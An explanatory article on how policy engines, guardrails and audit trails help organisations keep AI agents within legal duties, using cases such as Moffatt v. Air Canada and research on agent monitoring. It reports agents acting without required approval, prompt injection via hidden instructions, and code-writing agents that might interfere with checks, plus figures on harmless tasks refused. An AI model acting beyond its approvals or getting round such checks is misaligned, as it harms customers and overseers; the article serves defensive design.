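# Policy enforcement and audit logs for AI agents: the compliance duties they help meet and those they do not

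## What AI agents do and what their operators must be able to show

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, process refunds, screen job applications, pay invoices and write code. The rules that governed most of these activities when only people did them still apply when an agent does them. Some newer laws add duties specific to AI.

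Organisations use other software to keep agents within the rules. A policy engine compares each proposed action with the organisation's rules, guardrails check content, and an audit trail records what happened. These tools help with compliance, but they do not by themselves make an organisation compliant. The record of an action can lack the information a court asks for, or it can prove that the organisation broke the law.

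### Tool calls and execution paths

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act because a surrounding program treats some of that text as requests to outside systems and carries them out. Each request, such as a database query, an e-mail or a payment, is called a tool call. The program returns the result to the model, which uses it to select the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

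An agent's execution path is the ordered series of steps it has taken on one task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes each step by its type, its input and its output. The type is a call to the language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. The paper reports seeing paths of a handful of steps and paths of thousands. In a short path, an agent might retrieve a support ticket, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it.

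The agent chose that order while it worked. In conventional workflow software, a programmer writes down the sequence of calls beforehand, and a tester can walk through it. What an agent reads early on also stays in the model's context when it writes an e-mail later. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that many of the violations organisations worry about depend on the sequence of actions. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is writing to somebody outside the company, but doing the first and then the second may be a data leak.

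### Why approval before launch does not settle the matter

An AI agent given the same task twice may take different actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions, with only three tools (search, retrieve, answer). Ten identical runs produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs from six models on tasks closer to office work, involving contacts, calendars and e-mail. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the details of each call, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69.

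Yagubyan found the variation in call details mostly harmless because, unlike variation in the choice of tools, it did not predict failure. This is less reassuring for refunds than for calendar entries, because the details of a refund call include the amount and the recipient.

Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and ran them with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, above zero. Setting it to zero does not guarantee identical runs. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that tools in real use return different responses at different times, and a small difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. Even with an identical history, rounding and differences between machines can change the model's output.

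Newer models can still fail at a task they have completed before. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and judged each attempt mainly by the state of the company's records afterwards. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.53% of tasks. Many of the failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended without a visible error.

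*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a failure inside a company. It tests agents over a simulated workday in which other language models play their colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced an advertiser's show. The agent may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing, a requirement it could have found in the contract in its own files. The best agent tested, which ran on Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two it offered the slot without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the e-mail had reached the customer. Across 100 tasks, it succeeded in at least one of three runs on 84.0% of tasks and in all three on 50.0%. These figures overstate how often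 it would fail at ordinary office work, because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed during development. Even so, its results varied between runs of the same task, and a manager who had watched only the successful run would have approved the agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing agents repeatedly, with minimum acceptable results set before the runs begin. These tests give a useful estimate of the failure rate, but they can miss rare failures. An agent that mishandles one refund request in a thousand has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a fault. At 500 requests a day, it would then mishandle about one every two days, and the tests would not identify which customers would be affected.

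An organisation can rule out some actions before it launches an agent. For example, an agent without an e-mail tool cannot send e-mail unless it can write and run code that gets around the restriction. But approval before launch cannot settle how the agent will use the tools it does have. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), therefore says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that firms should test an agent before deploying it, and that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers afterwards.

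### Three kinds of duty

Three kinds of duty apply to an agent's work. Some require the organisation to prevent certain acts, such as disclosing one customer's data to another or misstating a price. Others require it to keep records. The rest require it to be able to show a regulator, court or auditor what happened and who is responsible.

The duty to keep records is different from the duty to show what happened, though both seem to call for a log. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging system so its engineers could inspect every call to the language model and diagnose errors. For certain systems, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires identifying the individual who checked a result, but the company's logs identified only the customer organisation that used the system. Closing the gap meant changing how users log in, which could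 raise privacy objections. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a bare log may satisfy part of a recording duty and still fail as evidence that anyone could have overseen the decision.

The policy engine allows a proposed action, refers it to a person, or denies it. Its main purpose is prevention, but each decision is also recorded, so an authority can later see which rule the organisation applied. A guardrail, as the term is used here, uses patterns or a model to estimate whether content breaks a policy. It can stop an e-mail that contains an account number, but it will miss some that it should stop. Its results are evidence that the organisation checked the content, not that the content was lawful. The audit trail is the ordered record of actions, policy decisions, approvals and outcomes. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it is the main means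 of meeting record-keeping duties. It also helps the organisation account for a decision to an authority, to the extent that its entries identify the people and reasons behind that decision.

### Who answers: Moffatt v. Air Canada

No tool can take over the part of the third duty that concerns who is responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and applied within the 90 days. He received nothing, although an airline employee admitted in writing that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

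British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

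The error alone did not make Air Canada liable. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed a duty of care and made a false or misleading statement without reasonable care, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Records of how the airline had tested and corrected the chatbot might have mattered here, but the airline did not even tell the tribunal what sort of system it was.

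Evidence decided much of the rest of the case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them. It also produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that this evidence would not have helped it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. A complete audit trail of the conversation would have changed none of this, because it would have confirmed Moffatt's account.

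A small-claims decision can support only limited conclusions. National Magazine, a Canadian legal periodical, remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability will probably be written elsewhere, and the legal commentary *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent can move money or change records.

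Authorities elsewhere have since taken the same view of who is responsible. The CMA tells firms that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it, and that breaches of consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So a company cannot shift responsibility to its agent, but it may still win the case on the facts, and it needs evidence to do so.

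### An invented lender

A hypothetical consumer lender in an EU country uses an AI agent for common tasks. The agent answers customers, reads their records, sends emails, refunds fees of up to €200 without human approval, and prepares credit recommendations.

The lender's legal duties depend on the field in which its agent works, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, so the place to start is an inventory of what the agent does. The lender cannot tell which laws apply from the word "agent" alone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act does not define the term.

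| What the lender's agent does | Duties it touches |
|---|---|
| Answers customers | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; accurate information under consumer law |
| Reads customer records | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law |
| Sends e-mails | GDPR; confidentiality |
| Refunds fees of up to €200 | Customers' contractual and statutory rights; financial record-keeping; card-industry rules if the money goes back to a card |
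| Prepares credit recommendations | The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems; GDPR rules on automated decisions; consumer credit law |

The use in the last row can change which duties apply to the whole agent. Nannini and colleagues note that a customer-service agent, which would otherwise face mainly transparency and data protection duties, can become a high-risk system once a company uses it in credit decisions. The high-risk duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which accounts for this year's amendment to the Act.

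Consumer credit law is more pressing. New EU rules took effect on 20 November 2026 (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026, *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις*, Cyprus News Agency). According to a European Parliament summary, they give consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

### Governance and enforcement

Governance covers who decides, who is accountable and what the organisation permits. At the lender, it includes choosing the €200 figure, allowing the agent to prepare credit recommendations and explaining any that are wrong. Enforcement means carrying out those decisions while the agent runs, for example by holding a €250 refund until a person approves it.

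Writers on the subject often use "governance" for both. Kaptein and colleagues, for example, call their whole scheme runtime governance. Their policy engine is designed to get the most useful work from an organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that break a policy below a limit, B. If B is 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. Staying below the limit cannot be the only aim, because an engine could do that by blocking every task. The mathematics does not set B or define a violation, so people have to decide these. A regulator has no reason to treat the chosen figure as permission to break the law that often.

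Either half can fail while the other works. At the simulated television station, the governance was in order because the contract made clear whose approval the offer needed, but nothing held the e-mail back until the sales manager had approved the offer. The lender could have the opposite problem. Suppose its customer contracts allow 60 days to reclaim a wrongly charged fee, but an employee enters the limit in the policy engine as 30 days. The engine will refuse every valid claim made after day 30, and the audit trail will show each refusal as a correct application of the rule.

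## How a central policy engine decides on each action

The idea of one checkpoint for every action is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and data and checks each attempt at access against the rules. Every attempt must go through the monitor, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

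A policy engine for AI agents applies this design to tool calls, checking each one before the surrounding program carries it out. Engineers at Amazon Web Services argue in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the check should happen at this point, outside both the agent and its tools. They recommend treating the model as untrusted because an attacker can change what it tries to do by hiding instructions in an email or web page.

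A small engine is easier to verify but can still have defects. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a checking layer for agents that run commands on a computer, with 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. A set of 313 test cases exposed four defects that design review had missed, including an approval that the agent could use more than once.

### One refund request, step by step

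Access-control software usually divides the work between several components. Engineers still use the component names from XACML, a standard for access rules from the industry body OASIS. People write the rules at the policy administration point. The policy engine is the policy decision point, which compares each request with the rules. A policy information point looks up facts that the request lacks, and the policy enforcement point holds the action until the engine decides.

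The division lets the lender's compliance staff change the €200 refund limit in one place without touching the agent's code. Suppose that a customer complains about a wrongly charged fee and the agent proposes to refund €250:

1. The model produces a tool call with the customer's number, the amount and the date of the fee.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the policy engine a description of it, including which agent made it.
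3. The engine fetches the facts it needs from the lender's records, such as whether the customer actually paid the fee.
4. The engine compares the request with the rules. The amount is above €200, so it returns "ask a person".
5. The enforcement point goes on holding the call until an employee decides. If the employee approves, it releases the call unchanged and the payment system pays.
6. The software writes the request, the version of the rules, the approval and the payment to the audit trail.

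AWS gives examples of refund rules in Cedar, its open-source language for access policies. One rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single "forbid" overrides every "permit". It therefore allows a $300 refund on a month-old order, but denies the same refund on a four-month-old order and denies a $600 refund whatever the date. The sequence of the rules makes no difference. Cedar also has no loops and keeps nothing in memory between requests, which makes its rules easier to analyse than ordinary program code.

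Even a rule this short can contain a mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The error is trivial in a tutorial, but it is the same kind of error as entering 30 days instead of 60.

The source of the facts also matters. AWS points out that a customer's status can come from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while values such as the quantity ordered come from the model's tool call. Taking the refund amount from the tool call is harmless because the payment system pays the same figure that the engine checked. But in AWS's example the order date also comes from the tool call, so an agent that supplied the wrong date could get a late refund past the 90-day rule, unless the refund tool checked the date again. The lender would do better to have its engine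 take the date from the lender's own records, as in step 3.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A rule that checks each call separately cannot catch an agent that makes three refunds of €150 to the same customer, because each refund is below the €200 limit.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy in a way that covers such cases. Each policy *j* is a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P_i is its execution path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns a score from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. It must be deterministic, always giving the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

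Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise, ignoring the path, the details of the call and the shared record. An agent permitted to read the customer database and send e-mail can therefore leak data.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives to a model. Telling an agent in the prompt never to e-mail customer data without approval makes it less likely to try. But the prompt does not perform the policy engine's function, because it produces no score and cannot block the e-mail if the agent tries to send it anyway.

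Jing tested such an instruction on three models. The prompt required explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and each model judged each of 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure overstates how often they ignored the prompt, because Jing's main figures count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent might grant its own request. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder to discount. Even with the temperature at zero, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

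In the design by Kaptein and colleagues, the engine keeps a small state record for each task and consults it before each action instead of checking the whole path, which could be slow when a path runs to thousands of steps. The record has entries such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps taken, and the engine updates it after each step. If the lender's agent opens a credit file that the lender rates 4 out of 5 for sensitivity, the record holds a 4 from then on, and any later e-mail to an outsider scores 4/5, or 0.8.

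A record this compact can omit important details. One of the paper's sample rules blocks a high-risk agent's external actions until an approval appears in the path. Read literally, the rule allows every external action for the rest of the task after a single approval. Jing's system ties each approval to the exact content the person approved and lets the agent use it only once. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get approval for one file and then substitute another.

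The shared record Σ is for rules that can't be checked from one agent's history alone. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending deal from its traders, and the two groups may use different agents. Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's reference implementation, updates this record with a short lag, so its engine may miss some violations when many agents run at once.

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, but a Google-led team has since tested how much it helps to check earlier steps. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine whose policies specify permitted sequences of tool calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then let it pay only a sender and an amount on that list. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken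 complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed the attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. The gap was much wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the researchers wrote attacks that used the same tools as the task itself. On a subset of 20 tasks, run with four models, Sapien ruled out 62.5–85% of attacks, compared with 22.5–35% for the lists.

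The lender could not adopt Sapien as it is, though. A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task based on the user's request, and the system trusts the user. That suits a personal assistant, but a lender cannot let a customer's message determine which refunds are allowed, so it would need to write the sequences itself.

### Combining the scores

An action usually falls under several policies. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

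v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms. Each term, 1 − π_j, is the probability that the action complies with policy *j*. Their product is the probability that it complies with every policy, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one violation. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.684 = 0.316.

The organisation then chooses two thresholds. The engine allows an action that falls below the lower one. If the action falls between the two, the engine pauses the task to ask a person or to give the agent a hint about the rule. If it falls above the upper one, the engine blocks the action and ends the task.

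Many low scores can combine into a high one. If fifty policies each return 0.02, the combined score is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. An organisation that blocked everything above 0.5 would block this action. The paper is inconsistent about this effect. Its formal section says the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but its list of open problems warns that adding policies raises it, which the calculation above supports.

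Multiplying the terms is also correct only if the violations are independent, meaning that an action that breaks one policy is no more or less likely to break another. Rules about customer data, confidentiality and external e-mail are hardly independent. The formula gives 0.64, but the true probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.02, if all fifty violations always occurred together, to 1 (50 × 0.02), if no two ever did.

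A more basic problem is that some of the scores are not probabilities. The 0.8 for the credit file is a position on a sensitivity scale. Another sample policy's score rises steadily with the number of steps, so an agent that has taken 40 of a maximum 100 steps scores 0.4. The formula combines these two scores into 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.88, which no one could check against the facts.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores indicate severity and are uncalibrated. Calibrating them would mean collecting many actions that scored, say, 0.7 and checking that about 70% were violations. There is not yet enough labelled data to do this. Until there is, the lender cannot treat a limit on total scores as a limit on the expected number of violations, and it should not present it to a regulator as one. Kaptein and Khan both have positions at Kyvvu, so they have a commercial interest in the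 kind of engine they argue for.

In practice the lender can avoid most of these difficulties by using yes-or-no rules. According to the paper, these will probably make up the large majority of useful policies. A single score of 1 makes the combined score 1, and scores of 0 leave it unchanged. With only yes-or-no rules, the formula therefore reduces to "block the action if it breaks any rule", and independence and calibration no longer matter.

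A policy engine's decision can still depend on an estimate. In AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, one sample rule forbids an action if a content filter's confidence that a message is violent exceeds 0.7. The engine compares the confidence score with 0.7 mechanically, but the filter that produces the score can be wrong. To repeat the decision later, an auditor needs the score in the audit trail, because an updated filter might score the same message differently.

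### Changing the rules

A central engine applies a changed rule to every agent almost at once, which is convenient when the change is right but means one typing error can affect every customer. Kaptein and colleagues recommend numbering each version of the policies and recording the version in force at every step. Without that record, the lender could not tell whether its agent refused a refund in March under the March rules or under a rule that somebody corrected in April.

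Software can help policy editors find out what a change to a rule does. AWS describes a rule that permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This makes the rule looser, even though it adds a condition. An order for 73 limited-edition items did not qualify for the discount before the edit, but now it does. AWS's analysis tool translates the rules into mathematical formulas and reports that the new version is more permissive.

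The same tool checks rules that a language model has drafted from a plain-English description. It can detect a rule that permits everything, or one that can never apply because it requires a customer to have gold and platinum status at once. It cannot detect that a rule has 30 days where the lender's contracts allow 60, because both versions are logically consistent.

Trying a rule on real traffic before enforcing it can catch some of these errors. AWS lets an organisation set a rule to "log only", so the engine evaluates it on every request and records the result but blocks nothing. The engine also counts the requests on which the rule would have changed the decision. If the lender had tried its 30-day rule this way, the count would have included every valid claim from day 31 to day 60, and somebody reviewing those claims might have noticed the mistake.

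AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the rule will not block current traffic. But a rule with a misspelled tool name would also produce a zero, because it would never match anything, so the lender should send a few test refunds that the rule ought to refuse. AWS evaluates each trial rule alongside the active rules but not alongside other trial rules, so the separate counts may not predict the combined effect of activating several at once.

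The log-only setting can also mislead an auditor. AWS has one such setting for each rule and another for the connection between the engine and the gateway, where the blocking takes place. The connection's setting takes precedence, so a rule can be listed as "active" while the gateway lets every request through. The log will then contain denials of actions that went ahead.

### When the engine does not answer

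If the policy engine breaks down, the enforcement point can either block every action (failing closed) or let the agents continue unchecked (failing open). Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They also recommend backup capacity, monitoring, and time limits after which the enforcement point blocks any action the engine has not answered.

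An organisation has to test that the system fails closed, as well as design it to. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system in 32 ways, for example by removing the policy file or making the log impossible to write to, and it failed closed in 87.5% of these cases. Jing also found a programming error that made the engine crash on certain requests. The software turned each crash into a denial, so in the overall figures the system looked stricter when part of it had stopped working.

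Failing closed protects the lender's money and data, but it also creates a legal risk, because while the engine is down the lender still owes refunds to customers who have a right to them. The lender needs a way for employees to handle urgent cases by hand and record what they did.

A company that uses another firm's agent may be unable to block its actions because it receives only the logs afterwards. An engine can apply the same rules to these logs and raise an alarm, but Kaptein and colleagues note that this cannot satisfy a requirement to prevent the action.

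### Systems in use in 2026

AWS made its product generally available on 3 March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules are written in Cedar, and a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them. When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so the model does not learn of them from that list.

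Microsoft published *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) a month later. The open-source toolkit accepts rules in several languages. Its checks attach to the extension points that agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) already provide, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points at which to run checks: when the agent starts and stops, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output is sent.

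Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine that predates most AI agents. Its rules are written in Rego, and it can apply them to any structured data that a program sends it. Microsoft considers both Open Policy Agent and Cedar mature, but notes that neither defines when in an agent's work to run a check or what information to collect for it. Microsoft's specification is meant to define both, and its rules can be written in Rego.

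| | AWS's Policy in AgentCore | Microsoft's toolkit and specification | Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the action waits | A gateway between agent and tools | Add-on points inside the agent framework | Wherever a developer adds a call to the engine |
| Rule language | Cedar | YAML, Rego or Cedar | Rego |
| Possible answers | Allow, deny | Allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person | Whatever the rule's author defines |
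| What the engine knows of earlier steps | What the request contains | What the surrounding program supplies | What the surrounding program supplies |

The last row matters most for the rules Kaptein and colleagues have in mind. Microsoft's engine keeps no memory, which makes it easy to run many copies, but the surrounding program has to send it the earlier tool calls, approvals and data labels each time. If a developer forgets to include the refunds already made that day, a daily limit on refunds will never take effect, even if the rule is correct. The lender would also have to add something to AWS's product to get the "ask a person" answer, because Cedar can only allow or deny.

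The systems also differ in how well they meet Anderson's conditions. AWS's gateway runs outside the agent's code, which protects it from tampering, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it. Microsoft's toolkit works at the level of the agent's Python software, not the operating system, according to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a set of independent technical notes. The project's own documentation advises running agents in separate containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine. An agent that can write and run code might otherwise interfere with the check. Kyvvu's engine relies on agents calling it before each step, so it checks every action, as Anderson's conditions require, only if the framework makes that call unavoidable.

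### The cost in time and in refused work

Checking a call against the rules adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for Aegis, a system that intercepts tool calls from 14 agent frameworks. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds, including the time to send the request to the engine and scan its content. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the added delay.

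Microsoft advertises a much lower figure, under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Tiffany and colleagues measured the parts separately in one of their Sapien tests and found that most of the delay came from intercepting and logging a call, which took 15 to 45 milliseconds. Comparing the call with fixed rules took less than 1 millisecond.

More elaborate checks take longer. Sapien's language model needed an average of 148 seconds to write the policy for each Toolathlon task, and between 43 and 100 seconds on AgentDojo, where this was most of the running time. A lender with fixed rules would avoid this delay, but it might face another that Jing found, which grows as the system ages. Jing's engine searched its log for earlier approvals, and finding a recent one among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds. Reading the log from the newest entry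 backwards cut this to less than 1 millisecond, though finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that size within a month or two.

Refusing legitimate work is usually the larger drawback. In Jing's tests, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly and 7.7% of the time with the whole system in place, but the system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). Much of the protection came from the sandbox rather than the policy engine. The sandbox is an operating-system feature that limits which files a program can change, and without it attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time. The sandbox also caused the refusals by blocking work in folders where the engine allowed it.

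These results come from one author and one Windows computer, and the 7.7% relies on a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, almost the same share succeeded, but they were different attacks from the ones the model had predicted. The results also cover only agents that type commands, which an attacker can disguise in many ways. A refund call has only a few fields, so a policy engine alone should do better with it.

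Sapien reduced completed work only slightly. Depending on the model, agents finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. On Toolathlon, agents found an acceptable alternative within one further attempt for 84% of blocked actions. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, because the blocked call was often the payment or email the user had asked for, and the agent had no other way to send it.

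## Which legal duties can be written as rules a machine can check

A policy engine can apply only the rules written for it, and many legal duties are not written as rules. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that the two differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver went too fast.

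Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, since a rule can have hundreds of conditions. A policy engine can check that many conditions without much difficulty. Timing is a greater obstacle, because when the agent proposes an action, no court has yet decided what the standard requires in that case. The lender can only predict what a court would decide and write that prediction as its own rule, which will probably block some lawful actions and allow some unlawful ones.

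Four of the lender's duties show how much this matters:

| Duty | Kind | What the policy engine can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves refunds above €200 | Rule about one action | Whether the refund complies, if the amount and the approval are on record |
| No e-mail to outsiders after reading restricted data | Rule about the order of actions | Whether the agent is about to break the order, but not whether the e-mail discloses anything |
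| No misleading statements to customers | Standard | Narrow parts, such as whether a quoted interest rate matches the price list |
| No discrimination in credit | Property of many decisions together | Very little from any single decision |

The lender set the €200 limit and the e-mail rule itself to protect its money and its customers' confidentiality. Breaking them is not necessarily unlawful, and the lender could follow both and still fail to meet its legal duties.

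### Approval above €200

Nian and colleagues call rules like the €200 limit "structural policies" because a machine can determine from recorded facts whether they have been broken. A check can show that an action complies, that it violates the rule, or that the record lacks a fact needed to decide. Adding more entries that lack the same fact does not help. An engine that receives refund amounts but no approval information cannot determine whether a €250 refund complies, however many refunds it has processed.

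Even this rule needs some interpretation. If the lender owes a customer a €190 fee plus €15 in interest, someone has to decide whether the limit applies to the fee or to the whole payment. The lender can settle the question by rewording its own rule, but it cannot do that when the ambiguity is in a statute.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London tested how much of a statute a computer could apply. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language that consists of logical rules. In simplified form, one of them reads:

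*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the UK on or after the day the Act took effect, and a parent of *x* was a British citizen or settled in the UK when *x* was born.

The program works backwards from the question to the facts. To decide whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it looks for rules that would make him one and asks the user for the facts they require, such as his date of birth and his father's status. It can then list the rules and facts behind its answer. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The working demonstration had about 150 rules, and the group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

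The translation also exposed gaps in the Act. For example, the Act treats an abandoned newborn as a citizen unless somebody shows that the child does not qualify. If the parents turn up later and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK, the conclusion that the child is a citizen has to be withdrawn, but Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for doing this.

The program could not determine whether someone was "of good character" or had a "reasonable excuse", because the Act does not define these phrases. It treated these conditions as met and gave a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The group handled ministerial discretion similarly, by adding the minister's decision as a condition. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, points out that this keeps the vague concept out of the program. A person still has to make the judgement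 that the program identifies.

The Act was a favourable case. The group chose it partly because no court decisions yet complicated it, and its vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail, beneath questions of dates, places and parentage. In a ban on misleading statements, the main question is whether a statement is misleading, so a program that answered "the e-mail is lawful, if it is not misleading" would not help the lender.

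Missing facts caused a different problem. Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. This suits exceptions, because someone who cannot be shown to fall under an exception probably does not. But for a newborn whose parents were unknown, it did the opposite of what the Act was meant to do. The lender could make the same mistake with its e-mail rule. If nobody has labelled a file as restricted, an engine that works this way will treat it as unrestricted and let the agent send its contents to anyone.

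*ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, with security rules written as a logic program. A tool's own description may omit side effects, so the system also establishes the facts by running the tool on mock tasks and analysing its source code. Sergot and colleagues had suggested that banks could encode their rules on charges and airlines could encode their rules on ticket refunds, the kind of rule that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong.

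### What a monitor can enforce during one run

The e-mail rule depends on what the agent did earlier. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. The monitor does not know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

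1. Each run complies or fails on its own, regardless of other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. They require that some specified bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples, which closely resembles the lender's e-mail rule, forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule. It starts in "nothing read", where it allows sending, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on it blocks every message.

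The second condition affects how the lender can write its approval rule. Suppose the rule allowed a €250 refund as long as somebody approved it by the end of the day. When the agent proposes the payment, the engine cannot determine whether the approval will come, so it has to block the payment or risk a violation. The lender should require approval before the payment.

Duties to act are harder to enforce than duties to refrain. "Answer every complaint eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer could always still come. A 15-day deadline makes it one, and the engine can detect a breach on day 16. But blocking tool calls does not produce an answer, so for duties like this the engine can only warn an employee before the deadline.

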